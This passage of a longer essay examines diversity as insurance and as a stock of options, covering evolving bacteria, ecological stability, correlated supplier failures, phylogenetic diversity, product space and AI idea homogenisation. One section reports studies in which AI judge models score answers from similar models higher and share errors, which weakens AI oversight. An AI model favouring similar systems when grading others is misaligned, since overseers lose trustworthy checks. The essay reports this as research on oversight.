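The remaining group evolved a more precise solution. A gene that normally keeps cellulose production off contained a seven-letter sequence that the cell sometimes copied twice by mistake. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble the rest of the gene and disable it, and the bacterium starts to make cellulose. A second copying error can remove the extra letters and restore the gene. Each added copy of the sequence makes further errors more likely. In bacteria with six copies, this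 kind of mutation was more than 10,000 times as frequent in that gene as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere had not risen. As these genetic switches became common, the share of lineages that died at each transition fell from 26% to 10%.

The gene's history answers part of the old objection. Before the repeats became dominant, the gene had collected 24 mutations, each of which had helped a cell at the time by switching it to the form it needed. Several of them restored the gene's effect by making the cell read the gene more often, which makes copying slips more likely. So the ability to switch quickly began as a by-product of mutations that were immediately useful. Competition between lineages then spread and improved it.

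In a second experiment, Barnett and colleagues started 32 lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy of the sequence and gave them only 24 hours for each switch, in much smaller populations. Every lineage that made the first switch by dropping the extra copy died at the next one. After ten switches, the survivors had an average of eight extra copies, and some had sixteen. Unexpectedly, when the repeats caused the switch away from cellulose, 21% of cases also included another mutation, compared with 6% of other cases, and some of these mutations improved growth. Bacteria that made the familiar switch early seem to have had more time to adapt in other ways.

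The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Insights into Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) presents this result as "adaptation with foresight". "Memory" would be a better word, because the lineages had faced the same two challenges dozens of times. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar repeats in genes that affect how they interact with a host, and the host's immune system repeatedly puts them under the same kind of pressure.

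If Barnett and colleagues had not let surviving lineages replace extinct ones, all four groups would have died out early. A lineage with a 26% risk of extinction at each switch has about a 5% chance of surviving ten switches, and even with a 10% risk the chance is only 35%. Barnett and colleagues call their set-up "contrived" and think that such strict selection between lineages is probably limited in nature, with infections as the most likely exception.

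### Familiar challenges and new ones

A lineage that has become good at switching between two old forms may be no better at producing a third. Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) tested this in Avida in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*. They alternated two environments, and tasks that earned computing time in one lost it in the other. After about 30,000 generations, they took the most common organism from each population and made every possible change of one or two instructions. This produced more than three million variants per organism, and they counted how many were perfectly suited to the opposite environment.

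| Environment during evolution | Median number of variants suited to the opposite environment |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Alternated about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternated about every 30 generations | 45,802 |
| Changed at random about every 30 generations | 16 |

When regular changes came every 30 generations, the organisms evolved to be close to the form they would need next. Random changes at the same pace had no such effect because they had no pattern for the lineage to retain.

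Kumawat and colleagues then let the mutation rate evolve too. It fell to very low levels in constant environments but stayed more than 100 times higher where conditions changed every 30 generations, whether regularly or at random. Finally, they moved the organisms to an environment with 127 new tasks. Organisms that had evolved with a fixed mutation rate acquired new tasks at about the same pace whatever their history, so having the old alternatives close by did not help. When the mutation rate had also evolved, organisms from the regularly changing environment acquired a median of 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor, while those from constant environments did worse than the ancestor. The same differences appeared when the researchers gave the evolved mutation rates to organisms from the fixed-rate experiments.

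So there are at least two ways to become more evolvable. Keeping old solutions within reach helps when a past challenge returns. A higher mutation rate helps with new challenges, but it also produces more harmful mutations, which is a waste if conditions stay the same. The experiment is limited because Avida's organisms reproduce without sex and can't sense their surroundings, and because the reward scheme prevented any organism from doing well in both environments.

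In *The variability of evolvability*, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025) simulated networks of genes that had to produce a target pattern, and alternated the target between two patterns. Across 105 pairs of patterns, changing the target sometimes helped the best organisms reach a higher fitness and sometimes prevented it, depending on the pair. In some cases, adapting to one target left a population where hardly any mutation improved performance on the other.

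Petak and colleagues examined 15 of the pairs closely. Only two showed a growing share of offspring that improved on their parents just after a change of target. In two others, the organisms evolved a single network that could produce either pattern in response to a starting signal, so they needed no new mutation. Robustness to mutation and average fitness increased much more consistently. Repeated change therefore doesn't guarantee evolvability, even in simulations where evolvability can evolve.

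### What the results depend on

Selection can improve a lineage's ability to generate useful variation, but the experiments suggest that it needs four conditions, and institutions would need some counterpart to each:

- Offspring have to inherit both the successful form and whatever made it easy to produce. In the bacteria, the repeated letters were inside the gene that they switched on and off. Sexual reproduction can separate a useful mutation from the gene that raised the mutation rate, which is one reason to expect this kind of selection to work best in organisms that rarely mix their genes.
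- Many lineages have to compete, and they have to differ in how easily they produce new forms. The bacterial lineages differed because each had found its own series of mutations for making the same switches. With only one lineage, selection would have had nothing to compare.
- Failures have to be affordable. Even after the repeats had spread, about one lineage in ten died at each switch, and the group survived only because other lineages could fill the gaps. In the group that died out, all the lineages failed together, so there was no survivor to copy.
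- Future challenges have to resemble past ones, at least for a lineage to benefit from keeping old solutions close by. A higher mutation rate does not depend on this resemblance, but it evolved only where conditions kept changing at a suitable pace.

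## Diversity as insurance against shared failure

Diversity is supposed to prevent shared failures like the one that wiped out a whole group of bacterial lineages in the evolvability experiment. People who apply the idea to economies or to AI usually count things such as crops, suppliers or models, and assume that more of them means more safety. Ecologists have argued about that assumption for fifty years.

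### Do more species make a community more stable?

Ecologists once expected rich communities to be the stable ones. In 1972 the theoretical ecologist Robert May tested this idea on a mathematical community of S species, each of which would return to its usual level if left alone. Any two species affect each other with probability C, called the connectance. The effects are random, as likely to help as to harm, and s is their typical strength. May proved that a large community of this kind almost surely recovers from a small disturbance if

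s√(SC) < 1

and almost surely does not if the left-hand side is above 1. With s = 0.3 and C = 0.1, a community of 100 species passes (0.95) and one of 200 fails (1.34). The limit is 111 species. Each added species creates more routes by which a disturbance can come back amplified.

Species in real communities are not linked at random, however. Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out the limit for particular kinds of relationship. When hares multiply, lynxes have more food and soon eat more hares, so the disturbance tends to correct itself. Competition and mutual help between two species do not correct disturbances in this way. With the same s and C as before, their formulas allow about 840 species if every link joins a predator to its prey, but only about 41 if the links are an equal mix of competition and mutual help.

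This only partly supports the case for diversity, because the number of species alone doesn't determine whether a community recovers. When Allesina and Tang arranged the predator–prey links as in a realistic food web, the community became less stable, and in one set of simulations the largest stable size fell from 314 species to 149. Having mostly weak links also made predator–prey communities less stable, contrary to what many ecologists believed.

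May's criterion concerns the stability of every species in the community, but a farmer cares about the total amount of grass. *Species Interactions Determine the Importance of Response Diversity for Community Stability* notes that whole communities are often steadier than the species in them. Diversity could therefore still protect the total amount of grass even if May is right about the individual species.

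### The insurance effect

Suppose a field of one grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and a second grass does the reverse. A field planted half with each yields 6 tonnes every year. If the grass that suits the weather also spreads until it covers three quarters of the field, the yield rises to 8 tonnes. Diversity can make the yield steadier and raise its average. The ecologists Yachi and Loreau described both effects in 1999 as the insurance hypothesis.

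The insurance depends on the grasses reacting differently to weather. Two grasses that both fail in a drought would provide none, however different they look. Elmqvist, Folke and colleagues (2003), in *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, named this property response diversity, meaning differences in how components that do the same job react to the same disturbance.

A coral reef illustrates why response diversity matters as well as the number of species. Sea urchins, small territorial fish and shoals of larger fish that roam much more widely all keep algae from smothering the coral. A local storm may kill the urchins and the small fish, but the shoals can carry on grazing. Another ten species of small territorial fish would have raised the species count without helping much in the storm. *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy* (Walker, Crépin and colleagues, 2023)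 gives this example and extends the idea to economies and public services.

They also describe "false response diversity". A fishing family might protect itself against a bad season by selling and repairing fishing gear. But if the fish stock collapses, nobody needs the gear either, and the family loses all its income at once.

Diversification at one scale can reduce diversity at a larger one. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, individual banks spread their risks, which looked prudent for each of them. But Walker, Crépin and colleagues argue that the banking sector as a whole lost response diversity because many banks used similar models to manage those risks. A regulator inspecting one bank at a time could have missed this loss, because each bank could have appeared well diversified.

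### Evidence from salmon and grassland

The best-known measurement of the insurance effect comes from the sockeye salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska. The ecologist Daniel Schindler and colleagues analysed more than 50 years of data for *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species* (2010). The fishery draws on several hundred populations, each closely adapted to the stream or lake where its fish hatch, so conditions that are bad for some may be good for others. The total return is 2.2 times less variable from year to year than it would be if all the fish belonged to one uniform population. Schindler's team calculated that a uniform population would force ten times as many fishery closures. SeafoodSource's *Population diversity vital to salmon fisheries* gives the difference as a closure every two or three years instead of once in 25.

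Nobody has observed the uniform population, so the size of the benefit has to be estimated with a model. But a comparison with a more damaged river system supports the general point. In *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010) found that over 40 years more than 90% of the Chinook salmon populations in the Snake River basin, in the northwestern United States, had become more synchronised with one another, a change that counting the populations would not reveal. The Bristol Bay sockeye showed no such trend. Hatchery breeding increased in the Snake River over the same period and may be part of the cause, although the timing alone doesn't prove it.

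Grassland experiments allow a more direct test, because researchers decide how many species to sow. *Biodiversity–stability relationships strengthen over time in a long-term grassland experiment* followed plots for 17 years, divided into 13 overlapping periods of five years. For each period, the researchers divided a plot's average growth by its standard deviation, so a higher number means steadier growth. They also calculated how closely the species moved together:

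Synchrony = standard deviation of the total / sum of the species' standard deviations

Synchrony is 1 if all the species rise and fall together. It is 0 for the two grasses in the half-and-half field, because their swings cancel out. As the title reports, the link between diversity and stability grew stronger over the years, so a short trial could underestimate what diversity contributes.

A total is steadier when its parts fluctuate out of step and when each part is itself steady. In the simulated food webs of *Response diversity is a major driver of temporal stability*, the steadiness of individual populations mattered more than their asynchrony, with standardised effects of 0.90 and 0.57. The researchers caution that this ranking may depend on the range of conditions they simulated. If it holds more widely, a country that relies on ten unreliable suppliers may do better to make them more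 reliable than to add an eleventh.

### Counting independent parts

Correlation makes it possible to say how much insurance a group provides. Take n parts of equal size, each with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If the parts were independent, r would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/n. The correlated group is therefore only as steady as a smaller group of independent parts, whose size is

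Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten suppliers with a correlation of 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6.

| Number of parts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number of parts can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between their failures, however many parts there are. At a correlation of 0.6, going from ten suppliers to a hundred raises the effective number only from 1.6 to 1.7. Keeping ten suppliers and halving the correlation raises it to 2.7.

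The same arithmetic applies to the ecological studies. For parts that vary equally, the effective number is 1 divided by the square of the synchrony index from the grassland experiment. If the salmon populations were all the same size, a 2.2-fold reduction in variability would mean an effective number of about 5 (2.2² = 4.8). Several hundred populations would then steady the catch about as well as five independent ones, which is still enough to make closures rare.

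Competition authorities measure something else. A common index of market concentration, H, is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten equal firms give an H of 0.1, and 1/H is 10, the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration. That result is the same whether the firms are independent or all build on the same software. Including the correlation gives

Effective number = 1 / (H + (1 − H)r)

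which is again about 1.6 for ten equal firms with a correlation of 0.6.

A concentration index can also make a system look more fragile than it is. In 2017 Australia imported 5,950 kinds of products from 223 countries and regions. Most came from only five countries, but an analysis cited by Walker, Crépin and colleagues classed only one import in twenty as vulnerable, presumably because most of the others were available elsewhere. But independent exporters can depend on the same route. When the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in 2021, it blocked the Suez Canal for six days and delayed hundreds of ships, regardless of who owned their cargo.

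The effective number measures how steady a total is, so it can miss large differences in how often everything fails at once. Suppose each of ten AI suppliers is down one day in ten. If they fail independently, all ten are down together on one day in ten billion. If a single shared component decides whether all ten work on 60% of days, and they fail independently on other days, the correlation is 0.6 and all ten are down on about 6% of days. But if each supplier separately has a 77% chance of depending on the shared component on any given day, and otherwise fails independently, the correlation is still 0.6 and all ten are down on only about 1% of days. The effective number is 1.6 in both correlated cases, although a hospital would care a great deal about the difference.

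### AI models that make the same mistakes

When several AI models give the same wrong answer, the failure is harder to notice than an outage, because their agreement looks like confirmation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

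Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More worryingly, more accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its AI model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm instead used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Between five and six firms ranking independently at random would exclude about as many, so applicants were getting far fewer independent opinions than there were firms. Some of this overlap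 may be justified, since firms that judged applicants perfectly would also reject many of the same people.

Shared errors also weaken the use of one AI model to check another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if they have nothing in common. In its general form,

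Similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues calculate the agreement from the probabilities that the models give to each answer, which captures more than their final choices do.

They then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the judged models' actual accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a larger model from Meta's Llama family, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. Goel and colleagues also found that leading models' mistakes had become more alike as the models improved.

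Some of the agreement may come from flaws in the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake, and better models will appear to share more mistakes. Badly worded questions could have a similar effect. These flaws might explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, but they don't explain why models from the same company agree more.

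Both studies used models that are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right more than 99% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting did not reliably pick it out.

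### Choosing models that fail differently

Anyone who wants real insurance from several models needs to know in advance which ones will fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to estimate this without looking at the models' mistakes. They start from the ecological point that diversity protects a function only if it is relevant to the failure in question. Two models may express the same idea but arrive at it differently, or express different ideas that they produced in much the same way. Tieman and Markou wanted to measure how differently the models produce their answers, which they call process diversity. Nobody can observe this directly, so they inferred it from text in three steps:

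1. They collected repeated answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts.
2. They used file compression to compare the answers of each pair of models. If two answers share patterns, a program can compress them together into less space than it needs for them separately. With C as the compressed size, the distance between answers x and y is [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y)). Two answers of 500 bytes each have a distance of 0.6 if they compress to 800 bytes together, and of 0.04 if they compress to 520.
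3. They shuffled the characters of every answer and measured the distances again. Shuffling keeps an answer's length and its mix of characters but destroys its order. They then removed whatever the shuffled distances could predict, which left a score for differences in how the models structure their text.

Tieman and Markou tested whether this score predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated families of benchmarks, including mathematics, science and reasoning. They corrected for how often other models chose each question's wrong answers, which deals with much of the problem of faulty questions. They also held constant the models' accuracy and how far their answers differed in meaning. More diverse pairs shared fewer wrong answers in all ten families, with an average correlation of −0.216 (95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122).

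This correlation is modest, corresponding to about 5% of the remaining variation in shared errors, and the average fell to between −0.11 and −0.13 when Tieman and Markou used better methods to compare meanings. Other versions of their score, which separate what is particular to a pair from each model's general habits, gave stronger results. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared mistakes once they held process diversity constant, so a buyer who picks models because their answers sound different may get little protection.

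The score also had some practical value. Tieman and Markou ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by an effective number of distinct members, which runs from 1 to 5. Under majority vote, the 200 most diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by groups of similar ability. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 against 71.6. When four of the five models had to agree, the main change was that the diverse groups declined to answer more often.

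The gain was small partly because the models, though they came from 20 providers, did not differ much. Tieman and Markou suspect that companies have converged on similar data and methods, and that some models may have learned from others. They tested the models on questions with definite answers, and it is not yet known whether the score predicts shared failures among AI agents that act over many steps and influence one another.

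Even so, the result meets part of the second requirement for a proxy, since a score built from ordinary chat predicted errors on questions not used to build it. Market shares have not passed a comparable test. Chin and colleagues cite a combined share of 88% for the three largest suppliers of language models in late 2025. However that share is split, H is at least 0.26, so the market is at least as concentrated as one with 3.9 equal firms.

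If the models' failures had a correlation of 0.6, the effective number of suppliers would be 1.4 at most. Splitting the market equally among ten firms would raise it only to 1.6 at the same correlation. Halving the correlation instead would raise it to 2.1, assuming the most even split that those shares allow. The 0.6 is only an illustration, and it differs from Kim and colleagues' 60%, which measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. But the calculation suggests that competition policy would protect users from shared mistakes mainly if new companies trained their models differently.

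### Protection for which function?

The correlation between two suppliers depends on the type of failure. Two companies with separate data centres may have almost independent outages, but their models may make the same mistake in interpreting a contract because they were trained on the same data. Two others may have very different models but share a power supply. Anyone who uses the effective number therefore has to specify both the function and the failure, such as keeping hospital records available during a power cut or catching errors in a tax calculation. Walker, Crépin and colleagues doubt that numerical measures can capture response diversity in general, because a strategy that works against one disturbance may do nothing against another. They also warn, drawing on control theory, that a system designed to resist some disturbances necessarily becomes more vulnerable to others.

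Like resilience, response diversity can protect an undesirable order, as Walker, Crépin and colleagues accept. If Brack's rulers recruit their two security services from different provinces, a mutiny in one is less likely to spread to the other.

In Arden the same property can support choice. If five AI systems can audit tax returns and they fail for different reasons, the government can drop one that turns out badly, and voters can demand that it does. That option is real, but it covers only who audits returns under the present tax system. The effective number would be the same if Arden had lost the ability to adopt a different tax system.

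A system can keep working steadily while losing the variety that keeps it steady. *Response diversity increases functional but decreases compositional stability of grassland communities* found that response diversity made the grassland's functions more stable but its mix of species less stable. The researchers suggest that species which cope well replace similar ones that don't, and that some of the replaced species disappear. A country could likewise keep its hospitals running by moving from each failed AI supplier to the next, with no interruption that patients would notice, until only one supplier was left. It would then have no backup if that supplier failed, and it would also have lost whatever else the other suppliers might have made possible.

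## Diversity as a stock of future uses

Conservation biologists also want to keep species that have no known use, because somebody may find one later. They call this benefit option value, and it differs from insurance, which protects something people already want done. Owen, Gumbs and colleagues (2019), in *Global conservation of phylogenetic diversity captures more than just functional diversity*, give two examples that a planner fifty years ago could not have listed: funnel-web spider venom contains a substance that could limit brain damage after a stroke, and Tasmanian devil milk contains one that fights antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

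### Measuring evolutionary history

In 1992 the biologist Daniel Faith proposed a way to protect undiscovered uses. Species inherit many features from their ancestors, and two species that separated long ago have had more time to become different. Protecting both should therefore preserve more features, including ones nobody has studied, than protecting two close relatives. His measure, phylogenetic diversity (PD), is the total length of the branches that connect a set of species to the root of their evolutionary tree, often measured in millions of years.

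Suppose species A and B separated 2 million years ago, C and D separated 6 million years ago, and the ancestors of the two pairs separated 10 million years ago. A conservation budget might then save any of these sets:

| Species saved | Branches | PD |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 + 2 + 8 | 12 |
| C and D | 6 + 6 + 4 | 16 |
| A and C | 10 + 10 | 20 |
| A, C and D | 10 + 6 + 6 + 4 | 26 |
| All four | 2 + 2 + 8 + 6 + 6 + 4 | 28 |

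The distant pair, A and C, has more PD than either close pair. The value of a species also depends on which others survive. Losing B reduces PD by only 2 if A survives, but losing both A and B reduces it by 12.

The economist Martin Weitzman published a similar measure in the same year. His diversity function, V, builds up the diversity of a set S from the distances between its members:

V(S) = maximum over i of [V(S without i) + distance from i to its nearest remaining neighbour]

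If a single species counts as 10 and distance is the time since two species separated, A contributes 10, C adds 10, D adds 6 and B adds 2. The total is 28, the same as PD. But Weitzman's function needs only distances, not a family tree, so in principle it could also apply to crops, languages or constitutions, though someone would first have to decide how to measure the distance between two constitutions.

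IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, lists "maintenance of options" among nature's contributions to people, alongside benefits such as pollination. According to Owen and colleagues, one of its indicators is the total phylogenetic diversity (PD) at risk of extinction, estimated for six major groups of species. The indicator uses information from EDGE of Existence, a conservation programme that prioritises threatened species with few close relatives.

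### Does evolutionary history capture useful variety?

In 2007, Félix Forest and colleagues ran an early test on the Cape of South Africa, which has more than 9,000 plant species, almost 70% of them found nowhere else. *Split diversity in constrained conservation prioritization using integer linear programming* describes their data, which covered 735 genera across 201 map squares. They found that the number of genera in an area was a poor guide to its phylogenetic diversity (PD), so the two measures would lead planners to protect different places. When they checked the plants against records of medicinal and economic use, they found that choosing by PD was the best way to preserve a variety of uses.

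Phylogenetic diversity (PD) can also understate large losses of species. *Extinction Risk and Diversification Are Linked in a Plant Biodiversity Hotspot* found that plant extinctions in the Cape might remove little evolutionary history, because much of the region's diversity is recent. A planner who looked only at PD might accept the loss of many species that grow nowhere else.

Mazel, Pennell and colleagues (2018), in *Prioritizing phylogenetic diversity captures functional diversity unreliably*, asked whether choosing species by PD preserves more variety than choosing at random. They used more than 15,000 species of mammals, birds and tropical fish. For mammals and birds, the traits were diet, body mass, time of activity and the height at which the animals feed. Treating the traits as dimensions of a space, they measured how much of it each set of species covered, then calculated

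Score = (variety with PD − variety at random) / (greatest possible variety − variety at random)

The average score was 18%, so if random choice covers 50 units of the space and the best possible choice covers 80, PD would cover about 55. The average PD-based set beat the average random set in 88% of the groups studied, which were either related species or species living in the same area. But when individual sets were compared, the random set had more variety 36% of the time.

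Choosing species by phylogenetic diversity (PD) fails to capture trait variety when close relatives have different traits or distant relatives have similar ones. In the Sahara, the cheetah lives alongside a related desert cat with very different traits, but a PD-based choice tends to include only one of them. In New Guinea, some bats separated long ago but still have similar traits, so a PD-based choice includes them all and adds little variety.

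Owen and colleagues, who include Faith and staff of the EDGE programme, objected that a test using four ecological traits can't represent every feature that might prove useful, and would have missed spider venom. They also argued that priorities have to be global. When they simulated separate choices for 141 reef regions, 22 of 94 threatened coral species were at risk of being passed over everywhere. Mazel and colleagues (2019) replied that their global and local analyses gave similar results, and that examples such as the venom are anecdotes. They wanted researchers to test PD against actual benefits to people, and named Forest's study as one such test.

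In 2021 Rafael Molina-Venegas and colleagues found that, for plants worldwide, sets chosen for maximum phylogenetic diversity (PD) had significantly more recorded human uses than random sets. *Conserving evolutionarily distinct species is critical to safeguard human well-being* reports that 9,521 useful seed plants were spread across the evolutionary tree more widely than chance would predict. But most of them had useful relatives in the same genus, and within that group both useful species and most individual kinds of use were strongly clustered. PD therefore suits someone who wants many kinds of use, while someone looking for one particular kind may do better to search among the relatives of plants that already provide it.

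The results for chemicals are similarly mixed. In the plant order that includes coffee, *Beyond phylogeny* found that groups with more phylogenetic diversity (PD) tended to contain a wider range of chemicals, but that choosing species to maximize PD was unlikely to maximize that range. PD carries some information about uses nobody considered when calculating it. However, Mazel and colleagues found that its advantage over random choice tended to shrink as the number of species to choose from grew, probably because a random set then covers much of the variety anyway.

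### What a country could make next

PD scores a set of species higher when they are more distantly related, because the species already exist and the task is to keep them. Most new industries have to be built, so economists who study a country's options measure how close new industries are to the ones it already has. In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007) mapped 775 traded products by how often the same countries export them. They reasoned that two products often exported by the same countries probably need similar skills, equipment or institutions.

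A country counts as a competitive exporter of a product if that product's share of its exports is larger than the product's share of world trade. The proximity of products i and j is

φ(i, j) = the smaller of P(exports i | exports j) and P(exports j | exports i)

Harvard Growth Lab's *Glossary* gives an example in which 17 countries export wine, 24 export grapes and 11 export both. The two probabilities are 11/17 and 11/24, so the proximity is the smaller one, 0.46. A new product's closeness to a whole economy is the share of its neighbouring products that the country already exports, with nearer neighbours counting for more:

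Closeness of product j = Σ φ(i, j) for products i that the country exports / Σ φ(i, j) for all products i

The complexity outlook index combines this closeness with a score for how much know-how a product needs. Complexity is high when few countries export the product and those countries export many other things. The index is

Outlook = Σ closeness × complexity, over all products the country does not yet export

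Suppose two countries both lack the same three products:

| Missing product | Complexity | Closeness, first country | Contribution | Closeness, second country | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.2 | −0.08 |
| Tractors | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Medical scanners | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Outlook | | | 0.15 | | 0.77 |

The closeness figures add up to 1 in both countries, but the second has a much better outlook because it is closer to the complex products.

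The index is not a count of options, because simple products have negative complexity scores and being close to one lowers the total. If the second country starts to export tractors, it loses their contribution of 0.40, and its outlook falls unless tractor-making brings scanners much closer. A country that already exported everything would score zero. The index also ignores how much the options differ, so twenty similar machine tools count as twenty opportunities.

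Closeness helps predict which industries appear. Hidalgo and colleagues compared exports in 1990 and 1995 and found that, for 79% of products, the countries that became competitive exporters had started closer to the product than those that did not. If a country's nearest export had a proximity of 0.1 to a new product, the country almost never moved into that product within five years. At a proximity of 0.8 the chance was about 15%, so countries usually did not take up even a close option.

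Small differences in how far countries can jump to new products have large effects over time. Hidalgo and colleagues simulated countries repeatedly adding every product whose proximity to one of their existing exports was above a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.55, Chile and South Korea both reached the machinery and chemicals at the centre of the map, but at 0.65 Chile gained no products and Korea slowly gained a few. Countries with similar incomes can therefore have very different "option sets", as Hidalgo and colleagues call them.

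The outlook index is also related to growth. Harvard Growth Lab's *Atlas of Economic Complexity Part 1* (2025) compares countries over three decades from 1978 to 2008. Initial income, growth in natural-resource exports and the decade explained 29% of the variation in growth. Adding the outlook index raised this to 44%, and adding the complexity of current exports raised it to 50%. An increase of one standard deviation in the outlook index was associated with growth 1.2 percentage points a year faster, or 0.7 points after allowing for current complexity. These figures come from fitting an equation to existing data, which is a weaker test than forecasting growth in later decades.

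Following the map too closely may also reduce a country's options. The longest jumps create the most new options, according to Hidalgo and colleagues, but are also the hardest to make. Chacua and Hartog (2026), in *Complexity*, warn that relying too much on related products may lead to lock-in. Researchers also disagree about how to choose targets. Stojkoski and Hidalgo (2025), in *Optimizing Economic Complexity*, point out that no theory or evidence shows that the usual charts of closeness and complexity give the best choices. Their own method recommends substantially different products. Close options are not always good ones, either. *Economic Complexity Alignment and Sustainable Development* (2025) describes countries whose nearest opportunities score well on complexity or on sustainability but not on both.

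AI could make the map out of date. The Growth Lab calculates its proximities from 50 years of exports and assumes they are the same in every country, so they reflect which products needed similar skills in the past. If AI systems can supply the engineering knowledge for medical scanners, a country that now exports only clothing may be closer to making them than the map shows. A country with many skilled designers could lose the advantage their skills give it. If a few foreign companies supply the AI, a country's nearest options may also depend on permission those companies could withdraw.

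Services are another weak point, which matters because AI affects many of them directly. The *Atlas* tried a complexity index based only on services, but the index did not predict growth. The data had just 12 broad categories, one of which combined accounting, engineering, law and management consulting.

### Does AI narrow the range of ideas?

Before people can choose a different future, somebody has to think of it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how varied AI-written ideas are by giving 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collecting 50 answers per request from each model. Software represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and used these to score the similarity of any two answers, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity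 above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page.

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which have almost nothing in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but some convergence remains.

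Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of the metaphors for time in data from Jiang's team used a river. That is very concentrated, but rivers are also among the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might have given similar answers. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers for comparison, but dropped them because the team suspected language models had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared 23 language models with people, using 390 requests in 13 languages that volunteers had already answered for an earlier dataset. Answers from different people had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.75 for different models and 0.86 for repeated answers from one model. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in every language except Basque. The gap in similarity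 between one model's answers and those of a group of people tended to be larger in languages that the model handled well.

Each request had only about three human answers, and the models' answers were four times as long. Davey and colleagues showed that length does not explain why one model repeats itself, but they did not report the same check for the comparison between different models. That comparison is therefore less certain, though it matters more for a society with several AI suppliers.

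Better instructions help only partly. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for unexpected metaphors reduced the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not a statistically significant change. *IDEAFix* (2026) similarly found that prompts could make individual ideas more novel while the models' ideas as a group stayed very similar.

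AI's effect on the diversity of people's ideas depends on how they use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people using ChatGPT each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike. According to *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), AI editing made people's wording more similar, but their ideas stayed varied when they thought of them in their native language. AI simulations of people, based on the participants' backgrounds, produced less varied ideas than any of the human groups. A country that used AI to polish citizens' proposals would therefore risk losing less diversity than one that used AI to imagine what citizens might propose.

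Science shows a similar split between individuals and groups. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a narrower range of topics as a whole. The study can't fully establish that AI was the cause, since scientists may adopt AI where data are plentiful, and those topics may already be crowded. Some crowding is useful because it helps researchers check one another's results. But individual scientists have a strong incentive to adopt AI even if the range of research shrinks.

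### From useful variety to political and moral choice

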